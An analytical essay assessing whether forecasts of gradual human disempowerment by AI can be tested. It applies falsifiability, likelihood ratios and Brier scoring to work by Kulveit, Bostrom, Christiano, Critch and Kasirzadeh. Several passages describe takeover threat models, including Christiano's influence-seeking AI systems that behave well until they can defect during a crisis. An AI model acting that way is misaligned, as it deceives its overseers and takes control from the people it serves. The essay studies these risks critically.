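# Predictions and Falsifiers in the Gradual Disempowerment Literature

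## The claim and what it takes to test it

Gradual disempowerment is the claim that people could lose their influence over major societal systems as AI replaces them step by step, without a coordinated seizure of power. The better-known accounts of catastrophic risk from AI describe AI systems rapidly taking control. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues set out the slower process in *Position* (2025), referred to below as the 2025 paper. It first circulated in January 2025, and the machine-learning conference ICML published a later version that July.

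### The argument

A societal system is a large arrangement, such as the economy, culture or the state, that people influence and that shapes their lives. The argument begins with two reasons these systems serve people as well as they do. The first is explicit alignment, in which people control the systems deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. The second is implicit alignment, which comes from the systems' need for people and does not require anyone to intend it. A government that depends on its citizens' work and taxes has a reason to keep them healthy and educated, even between elections, and a firm that depends on its staff has to offer them something in return.

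If AI takes over more of the labour and thought that these systems run on, they will depend less on people, and implicit alignment will weaken. Kulveit and colleagues argue that explicit alignment can weaken too. Consumer choice, for example, gives people less influence if they have no wage and little to spend. The paper adds that AI may worsen existing faults, because it can optimise a system more powerfully for its current goals. A media company that chases attention at its readers' expense could do so more effectively.

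*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026), a critique from the Czech Academy of Sciences, restates the argument domain by domain. In the economy, AI replaces workers and then the people who make economic decisions. In culture, large amounts of AI-generated material change how culture evolves, and some of it may exploit human weaknesses. The state becomes a bureaucracy that AI runs effectively, but citizens have no working way to participate democratically.

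The three systems also affect one another. Economic power shapes political decisions and cultural narratives, and cultural change alters how people vote and spend. The obvious remedy for a loss in one system is to use another. If workers earn less, for example, citizens can vote for taxes and redistribution to make up for it. That remedy weakens if the state is also becoming less responsive to its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the loss of influence could become "effectively irreversible", and they count such a permanent loss as an existential catastrophe.

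80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, a summary by an organisation that gives career advice, says humanity could be gradually disempowered even if developers keep AI systems from seeking power or scheming against them. It also notes that people disagree about how serious the problem is.

Disempowerment can be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off or grow richer but hold a shrinking share of influence. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer secure basic needs or affect outcomes at all. The first could lead to the second because human flourishing takes a substantial share of the world's resources, and people who had permanently lost their influence could lose those resources too, in the worst case to the point of extinction. The distinction matters for testing the claim because rising household incomes would be evidence against an approaching loss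 of basic needs but are fully compatible with relative disempowerment. People could also remain comfortable after losing all influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a future in which humans remain numerous and materially prosperous but permanently lose any meaningful say in where civilisation is going.

### The parts of a testable forecast

Four terms recur in the dispute over whether the gradual disempowerment claim can be tested. An indicator is a quantity proposed as a sign of how much influence people have. One example is the labour share, the part of national income that people receive for work. Proposing an indicator is not yet making a prediction, because it doesn't commit anyone to a view of how the quantity will change.

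A falsifier is an observation that would count strongly against a claim. Sigmund Freud offered one in 1895, when he wrote that phobias in people with a normal sexual life would refute his theory of anxiety. The philosopher Karl Popper later made psychoanalysis his standard example of a theory that no observation could contradict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* recounts that the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum cited Freud's remark against Popper. To find out whether a theory has falsifiers, one has to read what its proponents wrote.

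A crux is a question whose answer would change a disputant's view of the whole claim. Jedlička objects that the 2025 paper considers only feedback that reinforces the loss of influence and omits feedback that would hinder it, such as political mobilisation and open social conflict. His objection suggests a candidate crux, which is whether organised opposition will come early enough and be strong enough to reverse the process. Someone who accepts every other step of the argument could still abandon its conclusion if they expected the opposition to succeed.

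Finally, a conditional prediction has the form "if A happens, B follows", and it can be tested only once A has happened. Popper thought this was the normal form of prediction in science. Astronomers can predict an eclipse unconditionally only because the solar system is, in his words, "well isolated, stationary, and recurrent", and a modern society is none of these. He also warned against treating a trend as a law, since a trend can reverse when the conditions behind it change. That warning applies to the 2025 paper, which, as Jedlička points out, appeals to "the natural evolution of current trends and incentives". Such a forecast is much easier to test if its authors list the conditions on which the trend depends. They also have to define A in measurable terms. If A is "AI becomes a competitive substitute for human labour" and nobody has said how to tell when that has happened, then every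 failure of B can be explained by saying that A has not happened yet.

Popper demanded that anyone who claims support from evidence meet a condition: "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand". A scoreable prediction has five parts, which together meet that condition. The example in the table is invented, and nobody has proposed it.

| Part | Invented example | What goes wrong without it |
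|---|---|---|
| A named quantity | The labour share of national income in the United States | Each side picks the measure that suits it afterwards |
| A threshold | Below 50 per cent | Any fall, however small, passes for a success |
| A deadline or a triggering condition | By the end of 2035 | A failure so far is only a delay |
| A data source | Annual figures from the Bureau of Economic Analysis | The two sides argue about the figure and never reach the claim |
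| A rival view that expects something else | New kinds of work replace the old, and the share stays above 55 per cent | A correct prediction favours nobody |

Popper's account of testing explains why the choice of data source matters. Any observation can be challenged as mistaken or biased, and so can any check on it, so testing can stop only where the people involved agree to accept a statement of fact. Popper compared this agreement to a jury's verdict. It is far easier for the two sides to agree on a source in advance, when neither knows whom the figure will favour.

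The rival view is the part forecasters most easily forget. When Arthur Eddington measured the bending of starlight during the 1919 eclipse, the result mattered because Einstein's theory and Newton's predicted different shifts, so at least one had to be wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* describes how strongly this impressed the young Popper. If both theories had predicted the same shift, astronomers would have learned very little about which to prefer.

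Even a prediction with all five parts can fail to test for disempowerment. The labour share in the example might fall below 50 per cent while people keep firm control of the state through elections and live well on redistributed income. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* states that more automation is not enough to establish permanent disempowerment, which requires both the loss of influence and the permanent absence of realistic means to restore it. A scoreable prediction therefore also needs an argument, independent of its score, that the quantity it measures tracks influence.

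### Open-ended and bounded claims

No finite period of observation can refute the claim "people will eventually lose control of the economy", because it sets no deadline. If people still have control in 2040, or in 2050, they could still lose it later. The opposite claim, "people will never lose control of the economy", could be refuted at any time by a single loss of control.

Nobody can conclusively refute "unicorns exist", because there could always be one somewhere else, whereas one black swan refutes "all swans are white". Similarly, nobody can conclusively refute a claim that something will eventually happen, because it could always happen later. With a deadline, both the prediction and its denial can be refuted. "People will lose control of the economy by 2040" and "people will not lose control of the economy by 2040" can be tested with the same evidence, which will refute one or the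 other.

The passage of time can refute the claim that an event will never happen, but not the claim that it will happen some day. This asymmetry doesn't show which claim is right, so it shouldn't be held against people who issue warnings. Popper held that untestable ideas could be valuable and could become testable later. His example was Copernicus's sun-centred system, which at first gave astronomers nothing that could have proved it wrong. However, great confidence in a claim deserves suspicion when nobody has a practical way to check it.

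Neither a claim of permanent disempowerment nor its denial can be proved or refuted by a given date, because no single observation establishes that people will never recover the influence they have lost. A loss that looks final in 2060 might reverse in 2070. The wording "effectively irreversible" is a little easier to test, since one can check which means of recovery remain at a given moment. But useful tests will mostly concern the steps leading to disempowerment, which researchers can observe happening or failing to happen within a few years.

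### Evidence short of refutation

A claim that no observation can strictly refute may still become more or less probable. The tool for this is the likelihood ratio: how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable the same evidence is if the claim is false. Write H for the claim and E for the evidence:

likelihood ratio = P(E given H) / P(E given not-H)

odds on H after the evidence = odds on H before the evidence × likelihood ratio

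A likelihood ratio above 1 raises the odds that the claim is true, and a ratio below 1 lowers them. If the ratio equals 1, the evidence leaves the odds unchanged, however dramatic it is. Here, a falsifier is an observation with a ratio far below 1. This is a weaker standard than strict contradiction, and a fairer one for a claim about society.

An open-ended claim can become less probable without ever being strictly refuted. Suppose a reader gives the claim even odds, and its proponents have committed to a sign that has a 10 per cent chance of appearing each year if the claim is true and no chance if it is false. Each year without the sign multiplies the odds by 0.9, so after ten such years they have dropped from 1 to about 0.35, which is a probability of 26 per cent. The reader then has good reason to be much less worried. If the proponents had instead put the yearly chance at one in a thousand,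 the same ten years would lower the probability only from 50 per cent to about 49.8. How much the sign's absence should change the reader's mind therefore depends on the yearly chance the proponents commit to in advance.

For the same reason, the spread of AI through the workplace is weak evidence for or against gradual disempowerment. Proponents expect it, but so does anyone who thinks AI will do a great deal of work while people keep control of politics and property, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. More useful evidence would come from outcomes that the two groups predict differently.

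Forecasts that state a probability can be graded once the outcome is known, usually with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and lower scores are better. A forecast of 70 per cent scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not, while a forecast of 50 per cent scores 0.25 either way. Forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

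A single score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, so the method needs a series of questions with known answers. It also works poorly for very rare events, where forecasts that differ in important ways get nearly the same score. For both reasons, it can't usefully assess someone's probability of permanent disempowerment, which concerns a single outcome with no clear resolution date. It could score the same person's forecasts about wages or staffing in government offices over the next three years.

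### The assumptions behind a prediction

A failed prediction does not by itself show which belief was wrong. A theory yields a prediction only when combined with auxiliary assumptions, such as those about the instruments or other influences on the result, and any of these may be wrong instead. Philosophers call this the Duhem problem, after the physicist Pierre Duhem.

Early in the nineteenth century, astronomers saw that Uranus was not following the path that Newton's laws seemed to require. They kept the laws and proposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it. They calculated where that planet must be, and observers found Neptune there in 1846. Popper approved of this response because it produced a new prediction that could have failed. He contrasted it with that of the Marxists of his day, who in his view blamed counter-revolutionaries for the survival of capitalism without making a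 new prediction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the two cases together. The philosopher Imre Lakatos doubted that even the search for Neptune was a real test of Newton's laws, since astronomers who found nothing would have blamed the atmosphere or an asteroid belt. He thought that large theories give way only slowly, when a whole research programme stops making progress.

Forecasts about AI and society depend on many auxiliary assumptions. If the labour share holds steady through a decade of rapid automation, a proponent can reply that AI was not yet good enough, or that regulation slowed its use. Either reply is legitimate as long as it comes with a new prediction about what will happen once the obstacle is gone.

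The most awkward assumption is about how people respond to the forecast itself. The 2025 paper is a warning meant to get governments and researchers to act. If people then organise, pass laws and keep their influence, Jedlička could fairly say that he had expected this opposition all along, and the proponents could just as fairly reply that the danger was real and the warning had worked. Nobody could settle the dispute from the facts unless the proponents had said beforehand how much resistance their prediction allows for.

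## Forecasts made before the 2025 paper

The idea of a slow existential catastrophe predates the 2025 paper by more than twenty years. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted existential risks by how they would unfold. He called a sudden disaster that ends intelligent life a "bang", and used "whimper" for a future in which an advanced civilisation succeeds ours but gradually and irrevocably loses almost everything people value.

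### Gradual loss without a timetable

Of the scenarios Bostrom calls "whimpers", the one closest to gradual disempowerment comes from competition. Machine intelligences, and human minds copied onto computers, could reproduce almost instantly, so they would evolve far faster than people. Rivals that put everything into growth would outcompete those he calls "hobbyists", who spend part of their resources on things they value that don't contribute to growth. If property rights were almost perfectly enforced, the hobbyists would keep what they owned while their share of the total shrank. Otherwise they would probably die out. These two outcomes are an early version of the distinction between relative and absolute disempowerment.

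Bostrom thought this whimper had "significant probability", but he gave no figure or date, and said only that it might take a relatively long time. He wrote that it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25 per cent, but that number covers every disaster on his list, including nuclear war and runaway nanotechnology, so it isn't a forecast of the whimper. He also named no early sign or triggering event. His appendix comes closest to a test when it says that a whimper "may be the result" if no single agent ends up coordinating the whole world and evolution doesn't favour the activities people value. Because it says "may", no outcome could contradict it. Bostrom offered the appendix as a suggestive narrative, not a proof.

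In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano placed the whimper much closer to the present. He starts from the fact that machine learning is best at goals people can measure quickly. It is easier to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime, and easier to raise someone's wealth on paper than their real control over resources. He predicts that companies, police forces and legislatures would increasingly pursue the measurable goals. For a while people would notice the gap between the measures and the real goals, and correct the measures. Eventually the system would become too complex for them to correct, and they would lose the ability to steer it.

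In the early stage Christiano describes, people really do get richer. Popular movements demand reform but don't know what to ask for, and states that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. There may never be a time when most people agree that things have gone wrong. Optimists also expect people to get richer, and official figures should improve on either view. Comparing those figures with an independent measure could separate the two views, for example if police recorded less crime while surveys of victims found no fall. Christiano doesn't propose such a comparison, and it would be informative only early on, because he expects AI eventually to undermine people's ability to perceive problems at all.

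The second half of Christiano's post does include a triggering event. AI systems that seek influence behave well while doing so helps them gain it, and stop once society could no longer recover from many of them failing together. He thinks this would probably happen during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. Smaller failures might come first, such as an automated company that takes its customers' money and disappears. But he adds that a society that handles small failures well may never see a medium-sized one, so a decade without one would be only weak evidence against his account. He gives no date or probability, and the whole account applies only if researchers fail to make AI systems try to do what people intend. He also says that any precise picture of the catastrophe is bound to be unlikely. He is right, since each added detail can only lower a story's probability, but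 without those details his account makes very few predictions that can be checked.

Two Berkeley computer scientists, Critch and Russell (2023), gave the economic part of the argument its fullest early treatment in *TASRA*. *TASRA* classifies large-scale harms from AI by who is responsible for them, and uses a fictional story, "The Production Web", to illustrate harms for which nobody in particular is responsible. The story begins "someday", when companies start selling software that helps managers make decisions. Managers find that it can do almost their whole job. "Within a few years" software and robots together can do almost any work more cheaply than people, and firms that insist on human staff lose out to those that don't.

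Automated companies in materials, real estate, construction, utilities, freight and logistics, and precision manufacturing then begin to trade mainly with one another. Together they can build, power and supply everything they need without outside input. So far, life has improved in almost every country, and many of those who lost their jobs received generous severance pay. The story then reaches a turning point that its characters have difficulty perceiving. The companies no longer need to please people, and auditors can't follow what they are doing. By the time everyone agrees there is a problem, people depend on the companies for their basic needs. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen then run short.

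Critch and Russell attach no probability to the story and date its start only as "someday." They claim only that all of humanity could possibly be disempowered in this way. Unlike Christiano's story, theirs describes a structure that an economist could look for. The economist could measure what share of their inputs the most automated firms in those six industries buy from one another, and whether that share is rising. If the firms formed a closed loop, that would not prove that people had lost control of it. But if they continued to depend heavily on human-run suppliers, an identifiable step in the story would not have occurred.

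### A scenario set in 2040

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, gave dates and percentages, but not as predictions. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, caused abruptly by a superintelligent AI, with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller harms from AI weaken society's resilience "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse".

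She illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent control over 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Fabricated material has made rational public debate almost impossible, and surveillance has discouraged dissent. AI-driven cyberattacks then black out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and governments are too busy with their own emergencies to coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

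In her notes, Kasirzadeh rules out reading the 40 and 70 per cent figures as thresholds with a deadline. She calls the time axis of her diagram "purely illustrative", leaves the critical thresholds to other work, and lists identifying early warning signals among the open questions. She also leaves the probability of the catastrophe for separate investigation. A loss of only 10 per cent of those jobs by 2040 would therefore not contradict anything she asserted.

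She considers the objection that nobody could track or predict so many interacting harms. She answers that the complexity is an advantage because it directs attention to monitoring, and that researchers should develop the monitoring and simulate the interactions. This is a reasonable research programme, but the objection stands until someone carries it out. Her diagram also allows for temporary recoveries, so a few good years would not refute the hypothesis. Jedlička complains that the feedback in both her scenario and the 2025 paper only makes matters worse.

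Kasirzadeh expects systems to break down, which everyone would notice. In the 2025 paper's scenario, the economy and the state could instead keep running efficiently without serving people. Stable power grids and markets in 2040 would therefore be some evidence against Kasirzadeh's accumulative collapse but almost none against gradual disempowerment.

### Critch's probabilities

In October 2024 Andrew Critch returned to the production web and added probability estimates in *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (Critch, 2024). He gave humanity about a 15 per cent chance of surviving the development of AI and divided the other 85 per cent between two routes to extinction. In the first, people lose control of one of the earliest systems with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities comparable to a human's. In the second, which Critch calls "industrial dehumanization",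 people keep control of those early systems but gradually cede the Earth to AI afterwards, and die out through pollution, exhausted resources, armed conflict or all three.

| | Losing control of early AGI | Gradually ceding control |
|---|---|---|
| Total probability | 35% | 50% |
| Part that falls in the main period (80% of the total) | 28 points | 40 points |
| When extinction becomes inevitable | Before 2030 | 2030 to 2040 |
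| When the last people die | Before 2040 | 2040 to 2050 |
| Part outside the main period | 7 points | 10 points |

Critch describes the 50 per cent as "additional". When a reader asked whether the two routes were separate, he replied that they don't overlap, which is why he could add them. If people lose control of an AGI and automated industry then kills them, he counts that under the 35 per cent. The 50 per cent therefore falls entirely within the 65 per cent of cases in which humanity escapes the first route. By his numbers, the chance of gradual extinction in those cases is 50/65, or about 77 per cent.

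The same exchange clarifies that extinction by the gradual route would become inevitable between 2030 and 2040, and that the deaths would finish in the following decade. The post gives such dates for only 68 of the 85 percentage points (28 + 40). Critch's reply made a stronger forecast, putting the chance that everyone is dead by 2050 at around 85 per cent, which requires the other 17 points to fall before 2050 as well.

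It also quotes the post's figure for the 2030s as 44 per cent. The correct figure is 40 per cent (80 per cent of 50), which the post now gives. The post's other probabilities and dates were unchanged in August 2026, though an unchanged old post is weak evidence of what its author currently believes.

Critch does not say in what order industries will be automated. He describes industries that are together "sufficient to fully sustain a non-human economy" and refers readers to his work with Russell, in which management jobs are automated first and the six industries later form a self-sustaining loop. He expects healthcare, agriculture, education and entertainment to languish unless humanity coordinates worldwide to protect them, because they serve people and not machines. He runs a healthcare business partly because of the "potential elimination of the healthcare industry in the 2030s".

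Critch's explanation of why nobody stops the process differs from the 2025 paper's, which does not depend on anyone wanting the outcome. He expects between 1 and 10 per cent of people to knowingly tolerate the replacement of humanity, and to gain power from it until they die too. He bases this partly on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, from which he estimates that more than 1 per cent of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10 per cent, are already comfortable with human extinction in the service of other goals. These conversations are a poor substitute for a survey because the colleagues were not a random sample.

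Readers raised two substantive doubts. One argued that any technology able to run a whole economy without people could also kill them quickly, making the gradual route unnecessary. Critch agreed about the next decade but replied that his forecast also covers extinctions completed as late as 2050. Another reader pointed out that people who would strongly oppose extinction hold most economic and political power. This reader thought the harder problem was getting them to agree that extinction is approaching and on what to do about it, and that AI could help with both. Critch's forecast depends on a small minority overcoming that opposition, and his post gives much more evidence that the minority exists than that it would win.

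### Scoring the forecast before 2040

The AGI dates are the part of Critch's forecast that can be scored soonest. He gave AGI a 20 per cent chance of arriving in 2025 and an 80 per cent chance of arriving before the end of 2029, but he didn't define it in the post. The 2025 forecast would get a Brier score of 0.04 from a judge who decides that nobody built AGI that year, and 0.64 from one who thinks the year's best systems qualified. One reader offered him a bet and asked for his median date for superintelligent AI as defined by the forecasting site Metaculus, which would have supplied the missing definition.

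The central forecast is much harder to score, because nobody can observe extinction becoming inevitable in 2035 if the last deaths are ten years away. If people are alive in 2040, the 28 percentage points for an early loss of control drop out, and the remaining 72 are rescaled to 100. If none of the undated 17 points would have killed everyone by then, the chance that gradual extinction became inevitable during the 2030s rises from 40 per cent to 40/72, or about 56 per cent. On Critch's numbers, surviving to 2040 is therefore evidence for the gradual route, because it rules out the faster route before the slower one is due to finish.

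In 2050, any survivors could score Critch's 85 per cent forecast of extinction, and would give it a Brier score of about 0.72, which is very poor. If he is right, the score would be an excellent 0.02, but nobody would be left to record it. Bostrom described a related bias in 2002. Only survivors can look back on their history, so a record of survival is less reassuring than it seems. A bet on extinction has the same problem, so it makes sense for the pessimist only if the other side pays in advance.

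The intermediate steps could be checked. Official statistics on healthcare employment and spending would show whether the industry was disappearing, and surveys could measure how many people accept the replacement of humanity. Critch gives no probability for the first, and by calling it "potential" he commits himself to very little. For the second he gives a range but no deadline. He also says he wants readers to change the 85 per cent forecast, so if healthcare is thriving in 2039, he could credit the people who worked to protect it.

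Kulveit and colleagues quote Critch's gradual forecast in their review of related work, including its figures of 50 and 40 per cent and both decades. They present it as a further development of the production web, and say that the production web's account of control passing gradually to AI matches their own. They neither endorse nor dispute the numbers.

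## What the January 2025 paper says will happen, and when

The 2025 paper gives no year for any of its predictions. It quotes Critch's timeline of decades but offers none of its own. It also gives no probability of disempowerment and no threshold at which people would count as disempowered. It does make many claims about the future, some much stronger than others.

### From "will" to "could"

The firmest predictions are unconditional. Kulveit and colleagues write that decision-makers at all levels "will soon face pressures" to reduce human involvement in work, government, culture and even social life. They add that those who resist "will eventually be displaced by those who do not". Both sentences appear in the January version and in the lay summary of the ICML version.

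"Soon" is a vague deadline, but the prediction would have failed if nobody had felt any such pressure by 2045. Managers were replacing workers with machines long before 2025, and hardly anyone expected them to stop, so the authors would deserve little credit if the prediction came true. Because "eventually" has no deadline, a law firm that refuses to use AI and still prospers in 2040 wouldn't contradict the paper, since a rival could still overtake the firm later.

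Other statements depend on a condition. The authors argue that if AI labour replaces human labour, money will stop flowing mainly to workers. The consequence nearly follows from the condition, since people who do little of the paid work will usually earn little of the income, but it could still fail if the few remaining jobs paid extremely well. The claim is hard to judge because the authors don't specify how much labour AI must replace before the consequence should follow.

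*Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that the labour share will move toward zero but doesn't give a speed. Suppose the share starts at 60 per cent. After fifty years, it would be about 0.3 per cent if it shrank by a tenth of its value every year, and about 36 per cent if it shrank by a hundredth. Both paths tend toward zero, but they describe very different societies. On the slower path, the share would fall to 57 per cent in the first five years, which is hard to tell apart from an ordinary fluctuation.

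Kulveit and colleagues use their weakest verb for the last step, permanent disempowerment. They argue in the abstract that the process "could lead to" an effectively irreversible loss of influence. The lay summary adds that it "could plausibly lead to human extinction or similar outcomes". Like Bostrom's "may", "could" is compatible with any outcome. They do call the risk "substantial", which excludes a chance of one in a million, but one reader may take the word to mean 5 per cent and another 50 per cent.

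"Gradual Disempowerment" uses weaker verbs for predictions with higher stakes. That is reasonable, because people know more about the pressures on managers than about the fate of civilisation, but it leaves the claims readers care about most without a test. Some predictions are also hedged twice. The paper says of culture that "if current trends continue, AI's role might expand", which predicts only a possibility even if the trends do continue.

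### Firms, states, culture and prices

Several predictions are specific enough that researchers could start collecting evidence. One is that companies with strict human oversight will probably fall behind competitors that hand decisions to AI. An economist could compare similar firms in one industry, some of which require a person to approve every important decision, and see which gain market share over five years. The comparison would have to account for the possibility that well-run firms adopt AI earlier.

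Firms may instead keep people in control. Customers, insurers and courts may value having a person who answers for mistakes, and a few expensive errors could wipe out what a firm saves by delegating to AI. If closely supervised firms stayed competitive in many industries after good AI became available, other firms would have much less reason to give up control than "Gradual Disempowerment" assumes.

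The authors' prediction about the state draws on what political scientists call rentier states, which live mainly on income from natural resources such as oil. A rentier state's government doesn't need taxes from its citizens, so it has less reason to listen to them. The authors expect AI profits to have a similar effect. According to the lay summary, states that live mainly on taxes from AI profits "will have little incentive to ensure citizens' representation".

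The paper's prediction that political representation will suffer as governments draw more revenue from AI profits and less from wages is the closest to being scoreable. Finance ministries publish the sources of government revenue, and political scientists already compare policies with what voters want. A researcher could follow countries as their revenue shifts this way and compare them with countries where it doesn't. The paper would still have to specify how large the shift must be and how many years should pass before representation suffers.

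Norway is the obvious difficult case, because it was an established democracy when prospectors found oil there in 1969 and has remained one. A sceptic could conclude that institutions survive if they are strong before the money arrives. A proponent could reply that Norwegians kept working and paying income tax, so their government still needed them. Oil states also need people as soldiers, police officers and officials. If AI took over those jobs too, the record of oil states would understate the danger. The analogy gives some support to the direction of the forecast but little guidance on the size of the effect.

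The paper's firmest forecast about culture is that works made or distributed with AI "will likely outcompete purely human-generated alternatives in many domains". Market data could partly test this, such as the share of streamed music that musicians made without AI. But a novel would count towards the prediction even if its author used AI only to check her grammar and kept full control of the book. A test of disempowerment would have to distinguish her from a publisher with no human writers.

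"Gradual Disempowerment" includes one observed case of culture spreading through machines. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved as an emotionally volatile character called Sydney. Users posted their conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in other companies' models. The paper presents Sydney as an early example of a cultural pattern that spreads partly because machines reproduce it easily. It also reports that the harm was small and that companies now usually adjust their public models to prevent the behaviour. The case is good evidence that such patterns can arise, and some evidence that people can still suppress them.

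*Gradual Disempowerment* says that AI systems might compete with people for land, energy and raw materials, and that businesses might find it more profitable to serve AI than human customers. It suggests that people would first notice rising costs for goods and services that use a lot of physical resources. Some necessities could later become effectively unavailable. Meanwhile, anything that depends mainly on cheap cognitive work, including entertainment in virtual worlds, could become abundant.

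A price index that averages everything could miss this, because cheap entertainment would offset expensive food. A better measure would compare the price of housing, food and energy with the price of digital services. A widening gap would still be weak evidence, because housing in many countries grew more expensive relative to electronics for decades before AI could have been the cause. Researchers would need to show that AI companies' demand for land and power was driving the difference, perhaps by comparing regions with many data centres to similar regions without them.

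### Wages that rise and then collapse

The most detailed forecast is about wages. The paper charts a "simplified model of a potential future trajectory" in which AI takes over human tasks until none remain. According to the caption, wages "grow during the initial period but then collapse before full automation is reached". The remaining tasks vanish "in a fixed amount of time", but the caption gives no years and doesn't specify how long that time is.

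The chart follows simulations by the economists Korinek and Suh. Their 2024 paper, *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divides human work into small tasks that differ in how much computation a machine needs to do them. People can do all the tasks, while machines can do only those below a certain level of complexity, which rises over time.

The tasks complement one another, so doing more of one does little to make up for doing less of another. When machines take over the simple tasks and do many of them, the tasks that still require people limit output, and the people who do them earn more. As machines take over further tasks, workers crowd into the few that are left. Eventually labour stops being scarce, and an extra worker adds no more to output than an extra unit of capital.

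A small calculation with the model shows the effect. Suppose an economy has one unit of labour and four units of capital, and neither amount changes. Let *a* be the share of tasks that machines can do, and set the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task can stand in for another, at one half. Until *a* reaches 80 per cent, the model then gives:

output = 1 / (a²/4 + (1 − a)²)

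wage = output² × (1 − a)²

Beyond 80 per cent, some workers do tasks that machines can also do, and output and wages stay flat.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.20 | 2.56 | 80% |
| 60% | 4.00 | 2.56 | 64% |
| 70% | 4.71 | 1.99 | 42% |
| 80% | 5.00 | 1.00 | 20% |
| 100% | 5.00 | 1.00 | 20% |

In this example, wages peak at about 2.6 times their starting level, when machines can do about 55 per cent of tasks. They return to their starting level while people are still needed for a fifth of tasks. The labour share declines from the start, so it would give an earlier warning than wages, which rise for a long time and then fall quickly.

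The labour share in the example stops falling at 20 per cent rather than approaching zero. Once machines can do everything, it equals labour divided by the sum of labour and capital, so it keeps falling only if capital keeps growing. With 99 units of capital per unit of labour, it would be 1 per cent. The forecasts for wages and the labour share therefore need different assumptions, and one could be right even if the other is wrong.

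Korinek and Suh also let capital grow, which pushes wages up, so the outcome depends on a race between automation and investment. They simulate four scenarios:

- In the business-as-usual scenario, human tasks have no maximum complexity. Some always remain for people, and wages rise forever at roughly the pace that advanced countries have known over the past century.
- In the baseline AGI scenario, machines can do everything within 20 years, and wages collapse as that point approaches.
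- In the aggressive AGI scenario, the same thing happens within five years.
- In the last scenario, AI quickly automates many jobs but a long tail of harder tasks remains. Wages collapse and then recover once enough capital has accumulated.

The 2025 paper's chart depicts a future in which tasks run out, as in the two AGI scenarios. Its distinctive prediction is that wages collapse and do not recover, which observers would need years of data after the collapse to confirm. A fall in wages would not be enough, because wages also fall in the scenario where they later recover. Nor would a fall show that machines were about to do everything, since wages can decline even if full automation never arrives, according to Korinek's summary of the model in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024). Rising wages would also be ambiguous, because they rise at first in the chart too.

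Anyone judging the forecast would also need to know whose wages to follow. When Korinek and Suh allow workers to differ in skill, automation can leave a shrinking group of superstars with ever-growing pay while most workers' labour loses much of its value. Average pay could then rise while median pay fell. They also consider jobs that a society reserves for people even though machines could do them, such as priest and judge. With enough of these jobs, wages could keep growing after full automation became technically possible. This would count against the chart's forecast, and it would result from the kind of deliberate choice that gradual disempowerment is supposed to make harder.

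### Capability in place of a calendar

Korinek and Suh took the 20 and 5 years in their simulations from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who estimated in May 2023 that AGI might arrive in 5 to 20 years, or between 2028 and 2043. They then chose the distribution of tasks so that automation would finish in the required time. In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, Korinek describes the exercise as scenario planning under profound uncertainty about how fast AI will progress. Because the model takes the speed of automation as given, it can be used to study the effects of that speed but not to predict when automation will happen.

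The 2025 paper may lack dates for a similar reason. Its argument is about what happens to institutions as AI becomes able to replace people, and the mechanism would be the same in 2035 or 2075. A date would have made the paper partly a forecast of technical progress. If AI then advanced more slowly than expected, critics could have dismissed the argument about institutions because the forecast was wrong.

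This makes the forecast harder to score, because someone has to decide when AI has become capable enough. The lay summary sets a demanding condition. Kulveit and colleagues expect machines to become more competitive than people in "almost all societal functions", including labour, decision-making, art and companionship. Economists can compare what a human translator and a machine cost, but there is no agreed way to decide when a machine is more competitive than a person as a friend. AI might also replace accountants twenty years before it replaces plumbers, so the condition could be partly met for decades.

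"Gradual Disempowerment" also doesn't specify the delay between cause and effect. A government that no longer needed its citizens' work might continue to serve them for a generation out of habit or because its constitution required it. If its policies still followed voters' wishes after fifteen years, sceptics and proponents would disagree about whether the forecast was wrong or it was too early to tell.

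The authors could solve this without predicting when AI will arrive by measuring the deadline from an observable event. For example, they might predict that representation will decline within ten years of the first year in which a country gets half its revenue from taxes on AI profits. With an agreed measure of representation and a figure for the decline, a judge could score this invented forecast whether that first year was 2032 or 2060.

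Scenarios can also have fixed dates, at least for the near term. Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* presents several possible futures, and in the most extreme one gross domestic product is 32 per cent higher by 2030. In each scenario employment shifts away from cognitive occupations, whose wages grow more slowly than they would without AI, while wages elsewhere grow faster. Anthropic isn't committed to any of these scenarios, but anyone will be able to check in 2031 which came closest, which isn't possible with the wage chart in the 2025 paper.

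### When good news fits the forecast

Some scenarios in *Gradual Disempowerment* look like success, which is a less common problem in long-range forecasting than vague timing. In relative disempowerment, the authors write, the economy "might appear to be thriving by traditional metrics", with fast technological progress and growth. People might live on a universal basic income, while most economic activity could serve AI operations, such as building vast computing infrastructure for goals unrelated to people. The authors would regard this as an enormous loss of human potential even if nobody's quality of life fell below its current level.

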